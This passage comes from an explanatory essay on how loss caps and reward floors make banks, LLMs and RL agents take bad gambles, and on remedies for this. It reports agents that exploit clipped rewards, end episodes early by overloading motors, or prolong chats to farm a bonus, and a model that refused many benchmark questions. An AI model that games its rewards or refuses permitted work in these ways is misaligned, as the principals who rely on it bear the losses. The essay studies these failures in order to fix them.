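We would expect this pattern if a model has to reason well to notice that a cap makes the gamble worthwhile. However, the prompt stated only that play stops if a player runs out of money, not whether the player would still owe the rest of a loss. In its explanation, o3 assumed a loss would leave it with nothing, so the gold coin was worth more. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash assumed a loss would leave them at −$9. The silver coin is the right choice for a player who has to pay that debt, so these two models may have interpreted the rules differently rather than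 reasoned badly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its interpretation of bankruptcy between prompts. With three rounds, it treated a bankrupt player's final wealth as zero and correctly found that starting with the gold coin was better. With ten rounds, it counted the full $10 loss. Under that interpretation, the silver coin is best no matter how many rounds are left, so this answer isn't evidence that a longer game made the model more cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the gold coin in the three-round game without giving a calculation that supported its choice. It also put its balance after a loss at −$9.

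A better test would add a sentence to the prompt, either cancelling any debt or requiring the player to pay it. A model that responds to the cap should choose the gold coin in the three-round game only when the debt is cancelled. Jarne Ornia and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the amount of reasoning, but never the cap. They caution that they weren't trying to produce statistically significant results, and they leave a thorough experiment to future work. Their appendix prints only 13 answers, all from models released in 2025 or earlier. These answers show that a model's reasoning can lead it to gamble on a prompt like this, but not how often that happens or whether current models would do it.

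### Gambling without a cap

Language models also make bad bets when their losses are not capped. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a simulated slot machine. Each model started with $100 and could bet or stop in each round. A bet won 30 per cent of the time and paid three times the stake, so it lost 10 per cent of the stake on average. Stopping at once would therefore have left a model with the most money on average.

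In half the games, every bet was $10, and between 0 and 3.1 per cent of each model's games ended in bankruptcy. In the other half, the model chose the size of each bet, and bankruptcy rates rose to between 5 and 72 per cent. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, rose from 0.4 to 72.3 per cent.

A player could lose only its stake, and the prompt limited the stake to the player's current balance. Apart from rare bets that exceeded the balance, there was no excess loss for anyone else to bear, so this result does not show that models gamble because bankruptcy limits their losses. A model that went bankrupt had lost its own $100, and its bets would have been just as bad under full liability. Lee and colleagues use "cap" to mean a limit on the size of a bet.

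The ability to change its bet after a loss mattered most. When Llama had to stake $70 every round, it usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2 per cent of games. It went bankrupt in 5 per cent of games when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85 per cent when it could choose a new stake of up to $70 every round. When models could choose their bets, they also mentioned winning back losses more often in their explanations.

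Calculation seems to have had the opposite effect at the slot machine from the one it had in the coin game. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the difference in bankruptcies between fixed and variable bets. When Lee and colleagues compared prompts with the same number of extra instructions, telling models both the odds and the payout was also associated with fewer bankruptcies. With three such instructions, for example, the bankruptcy rate was 27.7 per cent for prompts that included both facts and 35.9 per cent for the rest. A model that calculates correctly can find that the gamble is worth taking in the coin game, but at the slot machine it will always find that it should stop.

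One of the study's results may have more to do with pass-or-fail scoring. In a second game, models chose between a safe exit and three gambles that lost money on average. When the prompt included an instruction to set a target, bankruptcies roughly doubled, from about 19 to 36 per cent. A target can make a losing bet worthwhile, as it did for the gambler who had $50 and needed $100. But this can't be the whole explanation, because a model playing only to reach its original target would have stopped there, and models with a target raised it during play in nearly half of their games.

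### Models that follow expected value

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, tests newer models and measures their attitude to risk more directly. It offered models a choice between a certain payment and a gamble with an even chance of paying more or less than that amount. In the basic version, the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, and the certain payment ranged from 5 to 15. A model's certainty equivalent is the amount at which it switches from the gamble to the certain payment. A risk-neutral model should switch at about 10 tokens, and a risk-averse model at a lower amount.

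The certainty equivalent of OpenAI's full-sized models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The second figure counts as risk-neutral because the offers increased in whole tokens. Most of the other recent models were also close to risk-neutral, though several grew more cautious when the stakes reached millions of dollars. Anthropic's two Opus models were the main exceptions. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of the realistic scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of their main analysis.

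These gambles never pay less than zero, so there was no loss to cap. The results don't show whether a cap would make the models gamble, but they suggest which models it might affect. A risk-neutral model should switch to a bad gamble when it doesn't bear the whole loss, so a neutral score on this benchmark doesn't show that a model would be safe with capped losses.

Some recent models also give less weight to anything besides the stated payoffs. Among answers that chose the option with the higher expected value, 35 per cent of GPT-4o's and 93 per cent of GPT-5.6's ignored the scenario and used only the numbers. If the stated payoffs stop at a floor, a model that uses only those numbers will leave out any loss beyond the floor, even if the prompt makes it obvious that someone will bear it.

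The models also showed some caution. In scenarios where the worse outcome had a drastic result, such as the authorities seizing a bank, some models refused to risk it, and rewording the question hardly changed their answers. Five of the nine models in the main comparison also answered differently depending on who would receive the tokens, and these five were at least as cautious for a person as for an AI system. Opus 5, for example, switched at 7.98 tokens for a person and 9.10 for itself. But the person in these questions received the whole payoff, good or bad, so the models didn't face the temptation in the experiment by Bosch-Rosa and colleagues, where the investor kept the gains and someone else paid for most of the losses.

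Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own. All their gambles had even odds, so the benchmark doesn't measure how a model would treat a small chance of disaster, where a floor on losses can do the most damage.

### Reasoning towards a gamble and learning to gamble

A model that gambles because it has worked out from a game's rules that the gamble is worth taking should stop when the rules change. For example, o3's argument for the gold coin no longer works if the prompt makes the player pay its debts. But a model that has become reckless through training has learned from its rewards that large losses count for little, and it may keep taking risks even when the prompt makes clear that its principal bears the full loss.

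The coin game, the slot machine and the benchmark all tested models that were already trained, so they can't show what training with a reward floor does. The TruthRL experiment in the previous section changed the rewards during training, and the model almost stopped abstaining when a wrong answer earned no less than an abstention. This is good evidence that training with a floor can make a model guess, but it doesn't show that the model would also take other kinds of risk.

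A researcher could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a reward floor and one with the full losses, and then giving both new gambles with no floor. The training tasks would need to include losses below the floor, or the two copies would receive identical rewards. If the copy trained with the floor took more of the bad gambles, training would have made it more reckless in general. If the copies differed only on the original tasks, the effect would be limited to situations like those in training.

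Some evidence suggests that a tendency to bet can carry over from one task to another. Lee and colleagues measured how the internal activity of two small models differed between bold and cautious betting. When they added this difference back during play, both models bet a larger share of their money. In one of them, Gemma 2 9B, adding a pattern taken from one game also changed its bets in another in seven of the ten combinations that counted towards the test. Training with a reward floor might strengthen a general tendency like this, but the experiment altered the models' activity directly and didn't involve training.

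## How can the incentive to gamble be removed?

A bad gamble attracts a decision-maker when the gamble's expected excess loss is larger than the true value it gives up. A remedy can make the decision-maker bear more of the excess loss, reduce its gain from a lucky win, or make the safe choice worth more. Each remedy has drawbacks, and most can make the decision-maker too cautious.

### More capital and more liability

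The bank in an earlier example owed its depositors 100 and could hold either safe assets worth 102 or a gamble equally likely to be worth 120 or 70. Suppose a regulator makes the shareholders fund more of the same assets themselves, so that the bank owes only D. Leaving franchise value aside, the shareholders get 102 − D from the safe assets and an average of (120 − D)/2 from the gamble. They prefer the safe assets when D is below 84. At D = 84, the gamble's expected excess loss has fallen to 7, which equals the difference between the value of the safe assets (102) and the average value of the gamble (95).

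A weaker requirement may not change the choice. If the bank owes 90, the insurer's expected loss falls from 15 to 10, but the shareholders still gamble. They stop gambling only if they have to put in at least 16 more of their own money, and shareholders usually expect a higher return than depositors do.

A regulator can also make shareholders liable for more than they invested. Shares in American national banks carried "double liability" between 1864 and 1912. If a bank failed, someone who had invested $1,000 could lose that and owe the depositors up to another $1,000. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018) used a change in marriage law to study how liability affected bankers' choices.

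Under the common law, a woman's property became her husband's when she married, so a regulator could seize it to pay his debts. From the 1840s, states began to let married women keep their own property, but the new laws applied only to later marriages. Suppose a banker with $100 marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank. If they married before the law changed and the bank fails, the regulator can claim another $75 from the household, so the couple can lose $150. If they married afterwards, the regulator can claim only the $25 he has left, so the couple can lose at most $100.

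Koudijs and colleagues compared New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bank presidents typically owned 10 to 20 per cent of their bank's shares. If a president had married after the law, his bank's loans and securities were higher relative to its capital by 7 to 10 percentage points. Leverage also rose within a single bank when a president protected by the law replaced an unprotected one. The difference appeared only where the wife owned a large enough share of the couple's wealth, which is consistent with liability being the cause.

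Protected presidents were also more likely to hide bad loans by renewing them, and to make loans that broke the rules. Their banks lost more capital and deposits in the depression after the Panic of 1873.

This is strong evidence that liability reduces risk-taking. The researchers compared presidents of the same age who had first married at the same age, which addresses the possibility that cautious men married later. They also allowed for differences between states. There was no deposit insurance, so depositors had good reason to watch their banks. Lenders may have restrained the oil firms that Gilje studied, but depositors' scrutiny in New England didn't cancel out the effect of lower liability.

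The study doesn't prove that the extra risk was bad on average, since even a sensible risk can lead to losses in a depression. Koudijs and colleagues looked for signs that liability had made bankers too cautious to finance new technology. Among about 1,000 manufacturers in 1870, firms were more likely to use steam power in counties with more bank capital, but it made no difference whether the bank presidents were protected. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive.

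Some reformers now favour clawbacks, which take back past bonuses if a bank later makes a loss. Dick Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers until it failed, received about $520 million from bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, and Lehman's creditors could not recover any of it. There is little direct evidence on how greater liability would affect modern bankers, because their liability has hardly varied. Investment banks became riskier in the 1980s after they gave up unlimited liability, but governments were deregulating finance at the same time.

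People can also move their wealth out of reach. In 2009, Fuld sold his wife a Florida house worth $13.5 million for $100. Even if a banker doesn't do this, he can't lose more than he owns, so greater liability lowers the floor but doesn't remove it.

### Keeping the whole loss in an agent's reward

A designer can often restore an agent's losses more easily, because a reward is a number and an agent has no personal wealth to run out of. To keep rewards small without creating a floor, the designer can divide them all by the same amount. For example, clipping gave an average reward of 0.8 to an action that gains 2 nine times in ten and loses 100 otherwise. Dividing the rewards by 100 instead gives an average of −0.082, so the action correctly counts as a loss.

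But the ordinary gain of 2 then becomes 0.02, which may be hard for the agent to detect if its rewards are noisy. The designer must also know the largest possible loss in advance, or use a method that adapts the scale, such as Pop-Art, which had trouble with the rare, huge loss in Asterix.

If rewards have to stay within a range, the designer could carry the clipped part forward and count it in later steps. In the earlier example, clipping each change to between −0.3 and 0.3 let an agent gain 0.3 by breaking a condition in one step and restoring it over two. Carrying the clipped amounts forward would remove that gain. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their clipped progress rewards may not add up to the agent's final progress, and they don't claim that these rewards leave the best policy unchanged.

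| Step | True change | Brought forward | Reward | Carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break the condition | −0.83 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.53 |
| Repair it | +0.50 | −0.53 | −0.03 | 0 |
| Establish it again | +0.33 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.03 |

The last 0.03 arrives in the next step, so the whole cycle earns nothing. But the repair now earns slightly less than zero, even though it was the right action. The agent therefore has to observe how much of the loss is still to be deducted, or it may learn not to make repairs. If an episode ends before a loss is fully deducted, the designer has to deduct the rest at once, or the agent escapes it. Discounting also shrinks late deductions. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 100 deducted at 1 per step counts as only about 63.

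### How bad should an early ending be?

Restoring the losses within an episode doesn't help if the agent can escape a bad future by ending the episode. The designer can prevent this by giving failure a low enough value. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) treats the end of an episode as a state that the agent can never leave and that pays a reward of r_term at every step, so the state is worth r_term/(1 − γ).

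Suppose no reward in the task is below r_min. However badly the agent does, continuing for ever is then worth at least

r_min + γ·r_min + γ²·r_min + … = r_min/(1 − γ).

If failure has this value, failing is never better for an agent than carrying on. The delivery robot that preferred a probable crash had a lowest reward of −1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 a crash would count as −100 and the careful route would be better.

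Subtracting r_min from every reward has the same effect if endings keep a value of zero, because no reward is then negative. But this makes a successful ending look no better than the worst continuation, so the agent may put off finishing the task. Giving failure a separate value from success avoids this problem.

Kobayashi's method starts from the estimated value of the final state instead of using the bound itself, and subtracts an amount that shrinks as the agent's situation becomes steadier. He tested it on a simulated double pendulum, after subtracting 10 from every reward so that all were negative. With two learning algorithms, agents that treated the value of failure as zero scored an average of about 36, while agents using his method scored about 6,020 and 8,130.

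He also tested a real robot that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing. All its rewards were negative, and an attempt ended if any motor drew more than 1 ampere. When failure had a value of zero, the robot learned to overload its motors as quickly as possible. With his method, it learned to swing while keeping the current down. He ran only three trials with each method, but the result fits the theory well.

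A low value for failure can make an agent much too cautious. Suppose most steps give a reward of −1, but a rare accident gives −500. With γ = 0.99, the bound is −50,000, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of failure counts as a loss of 50. The agent would take a 40-step detour to avoid that risk, even if the principal would really lose only 100 from a failure. Kobayashi's milder method can also make an agent explore too much. In one version of a simulated arm-reaching task, the method scored −11.4, compared with −8.6 when endings had a value of zero.

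The bound can even encourage gambling if ruin is certain. An earlier section described an agent that could only postpone a catastrophe. Its lowest reward was −50 and its discount factor was 0.95, so the bound is −1,000. A penalty of that size made the agent gamble for a delay.

The bound also excludes the damage a failure does. If a crash destroys something valuable, the designer has to add that loss separately.

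### Sharing the gains from risk

Lenders can reduce what shareholders gain from a risky project. A covenant can forbid the project, but lenders have to foresee it, write the condition and check that the firm obeys. Convertible debt requires less foresight. It gives lenders the right to exchange their debt for shares, so they share in any large gain.

In an earlier example, a firm owed 100, and its shareholders preferred an even chance of 160 or 20 to a certain 105. Suppose the lenders can exchange their debt for 94 per cent of the shares. If the gamble succeeds, they will do so, leaving the original shareholders with 9.6. The gamble is now worth only 4.8 to the original shareholders, so they choose the safe project, which gives them 5. But they would also refuse an even chance of 160 or 60, even though it averages 110, which is more than the safe project's 105.

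Authorities can also convert debt into shares when a bank fails. Lambrecht and Tse (2023), in *Liquidation, Bailout, and Bail-In*, model a bank whose insiders choose how much to lend and how badly a rare crash would damage the loans. If a court liquidates a failed bank, the insiders get nothing, however insolvent it is. This gives them an incentive to make the loans as vulnerable to a crash as possible, because such loans pay more in good times. If the authorities instead convert debt into shares and keep the bank open, the insiders still have a stake in what survives, and lending, debt and exposure to a crash are lowest. Cancelling part of the debt without giving the lenders shares is less effective.

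In the model, the bank creates far less value under conversion than when the government promises to rescue it. A promised rescue makes failure more likely than liquidation does, but each failure causes smaller losses. Capital requirements reduce lending and risk under all these rules without changing their ranking. These predictions still need testing against real banks.

### Why a bonus can defeat itself

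*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies how to pay an agent who can gamble with the results of its work at no cost. Suppose a worker can produce between 0 and 100 units, and an employer pays a bonus of 50 only for reaching 100. A worker on course for 60 units would get nothing. If the worker can turn those 60 units into a 60 per cent chance of 100 and a 40 per cent chance of zero, average output is still 60, but average pay rises to 30.

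A worker on course for x units of output can always earn an average of x/2 by gambling in this way, so the bonus motivates the worker no more than a payment of half a unit of money for each unit of output. The employer might as well offer that payment instead, because it costs the same on average and gives the worker no reason to gamble.

Barron and colleagues prove that an employer can always do at least as well with a contract that removes the reason to gamble. Wherever pay is convex, a risk-neutral agent can gamble between a lower and a higher output to earn the average of the two payments, so the employer gains nothing from the convexity. If the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability, the best contract is linear, paying the same extra amount for each extra unit of output.

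To remove the incentive to gamble, the employer gives up some or all of the advantage of a convex contract. If gambling were impossible, such a contract would be the cheapest way to motivate an agent with limited liability, because it concentrates pay on high output. The employer can keep some of that advantage if the agent bears a cost that rises with the variance of the noise it adds. The best contract is then slightly convex, but not enough to make gambling worthwhile.

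The straight line also has to extend to the worst possible outcome. Suppose an agent can lose at most 4 and has to bear a tenth of every loss down to −1,000. Its pay must then be 96 when the outcome is zero, so that it is −4 when the outcome is −1,000. The extra 96 would be expensive to give a human manager but costs nothing to give a software agent, although an extra reward at every step could change how long the agent spends on a task.

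Pass-or-fail scoring resembles the bonus. In an earlier example, an agent that needed 60 points chose a one-in-five chance of 70 over a certain 50. If credit were proportional to points, with full credit at 60, the safe method would earn 0.83 and the gamble would earn 0.2 on average. Partial credit is a good remedy if partial results are useful to the principal. If half a bug fix is worthless, partial credit may teach the agent to stop halfway.

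### Ending the reward by degrees

Some tasks have limits that an agent should never exceed, such as the force a robot's motors can safely produce. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) end the episode as soon as the agent exceeds its limit and give it a fixed final reward. They prove that if this reward is low enough, the best policy in the shortened task is also the best policy that stays within the limit. Their proof covers deterministic tasks, where a policy either exceeds the limit or doesn't, so a low enough final reward makes every violation a bad choice.

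Stopping early also keeps the agent from exploring states that it should never enter. If 600 of a task's 1,000 states are off limits, stopping early reduces the worst-case loss from learning by a factor of about 2.5, according to the paper's formula. But the agent also sees less of the task. In a room with lava, for example, an agent's early episodes may end before it gets far from its starting point.

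Ending every episode at the limit also has the same defect as a reward floor. Once the agent has broken the limit, breaking it by more costs nothing extra. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, instead make the probability of losing all future reward grow with the size of the violation:

probability = p_max × (violation / recent maximum violation).

The probability that a violation ends the episode can't exceed p_max, which the designer sets for each limit. Suppose the agent expects 80 in future reward and p_max is 0.25. A violation as large as the recent maximum reduces that expected reward by 20, and one a tenth as large reduces it by 2. The agent therefore always has a reason to reduce a violation. In training, the algorithm gives later rewards less weight instead of ending the episode.

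This works only if rewards are never negative, since otherwise a larger violation could relieve the agent of more of a bad future.

Chane-Sane and colleagues trained Solo-12, a four-legged robot, with more than 60 limits, including limits on joint force, collisions and walking style. When any violation ended all future reward, the robot learned nothing, probably because it always broke some limit at the start. When violations instead ended future reward with a graded probability, it learned to walk in simulation and exceeded the joint force limit 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for a competing method, which also earned less reward.

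On real obstacles, the robot succeeded in 79.4 per cent of attempts, but it often would not climb stairs sideways and did so only 42.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers also treated following speed commands as a limit, it climbed the stairs sideways 85 per cent of the time but exceeded the force limit more often. This is good evidence that grading helps an agent learn to respect limits, though none of the tests included a gamble that would let the robot escape a loss.

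### Rewarding safe actions

A designer can also make the safe action more attractive. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study the case where the designer can change the reward for each outcome but not for each action. They prove that the designer can rule out a bad outcome if the agent has a safe action that shares no possible outcomes with the action that can lead to the bad one. The designer adds a bonus to every outcome of the safe action and raises it until the agent prefers that action. The floor doesn't interfere with the bonus because it only limits how low a reward can go.

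They conclude that penalties are ineffective when an agent's resources are limited, and illustrate this with their AI assistant. With a satisfaction budget of 10 and one round left, the assistant chose a very detailed answer that could leave the user very dissatisfied, at a loss of 100. Adding a penalty of 1,000 for that outcome changes nothing, because the agent can't lose more than its budget. It receives max(−10, −100 − 1,000) = −10, the same as without the penalty.

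The penalty fails because the formula adds it to the loss before applying the cap. A designer who can apply the penalty after the cap avoids this problem. A further penalty of p then lowers the value of the detailed answer to 9 − 0.05p, while the moderate answer is still worth 8, so any penalty above 20 changes the assistant's choice.

| | Ask for more detail | Moderate answer | Very detailed answer |
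|---|---|---|---|
| True expected value | 1 | 7 | 4.5 |
| Value to the assistant | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| With a penalty of 1,000, inside the cap | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| With a penalty of 30, outside the cap | 1 | 8 | 7.5 |
| With a bonus of 10 for a neutral user | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| With a bonus of 60 unless the user is very dissatisfied | 61 | 67 | 66 |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues' claim is therefore right for an agent that can't receive a loss beyond its budget. In ordinary training, a designer can usually apply a penalty after the budget runs out, if the software doesn't clip it. A penalty equal to the excess loss would give the assistant the true values in the first row.

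The proposed solution is to give the assistant a large bonus for leaving the user neutral. This prevents the very detailed answer, but the assistant then asks the user for more detail, which is worth less to the user than a moderate answer. The bonus in the last row avoids this problem because an action that never leaves the user very dissatisfied always earns the bonus of 60, while the very detailed answer earns it only 95 per cent of the time.

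The last row also works if the assistant can't ask for more detail, although Jarne Ornia and colleagues say that ruling out the bad outcome would then be impossible at low budgets. The moderate and detailed answers can both lead to a satisfied user, but the designer needs only one action that never leads to the bad outcome. A bonus this large may still distort other choices. In a longer conversation, for example, the assistant might prolong the exchange to collect the bonus again.

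Another suggested remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. The extra planning needed is roughly inversely proportional to how much safer the safe action is. In the coin game, the silver coin was safer by 0.5, and planning nine rounds ahead was enough to make the agent start cautiously. For the assistant, asking for more detail was safer than giving the very detailed answer by only 0.05, so it had to plan at least 100 rounds ahead. Longer plans take more computing time and can make the assistant too cautious.

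### A loss that never happens

An agent with a reward floor may have much to gain from a gamble and little to lose. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, design an agent in the opposite position. Its real rewards are between 0 and 1, but it believes a reward of −L is possible, where L is large. Once it has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from a new plan and, as far as it knows, a great deal to lose.

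Ebtekar and Cohen measure value as a weighted average of future rewards, so it can't be more than 1. If the agent thinks a plan has probability q of leading to −L for ever, the plan's value is at most

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)q.

If even the best plan has a value of −1 or less, the agent hands control to a mentor, which is a person or another policy that the designers trust. With L = 999, q = 1/500 is enough to trigger the handover.

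The agent can believe in a loss it has never seen because it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate, giving more weight to shorter programs. Some of these environments match all its experience so far but give a reward of −L for ever after a certain event, such as the first deletion of a company's records. Until that event happens, the agent's experience can't rule them out. Events that are simple to describe need shorter programs, so the agent gives more weight to environments in which they trigger the loss.

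Ebtekar and Cohen prove two guarantees:

- **Safety.** If a program of K bits can recognise an event, and L is at least 2^(K + C) for some constant C, the agent will never cause that event before a mentor does.
- **Capability.** The agent also follows mentors at random times to learn from them. In the long run, it does about as well as the best mentor or better, except in a vanishing share of steps.

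Stronger protection requires more help from the mentors. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required for the safety guarantee, so 20 extra bits make it about a million times larger. The upper bound on how often the agent hands control to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. Learning from mentors also takes a long time. With the schedule used in the proof and γ = 0.99, a mentor would still be in control about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about 26 per cent after a billion.

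No computer can run this agent exactly, because it would have to work out the consequences of every possible program. Versions that a computer could run are still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that engineers can train neural networks to have similar pessimism, but they haven't tested the idea in experiments.

The agent also avoids harmless novelty. If its mentors can't achieve some superhuman result, the agent may never try to. The guarantee depends on the mentors never causing the disaster themselves. A mentor may also be unable to stop a successor that the agent builds if that successor lacks the agent's pessimism.

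An imagined loss also does little to prevent kinds of loss the agent has already seen. Suppose a mentor accidentally breaks a machine, and the agent sees its reward fall only to zero, for one step. Each time this happens without a reward of −L, the agent has less reason to expect −L from breaking a machine, and the safety guarantee eventually stops applying. The agent could then learn to break machines whenever doing so earns more than one step's reward, unless the designer also includes the machine's real cost in the reward.
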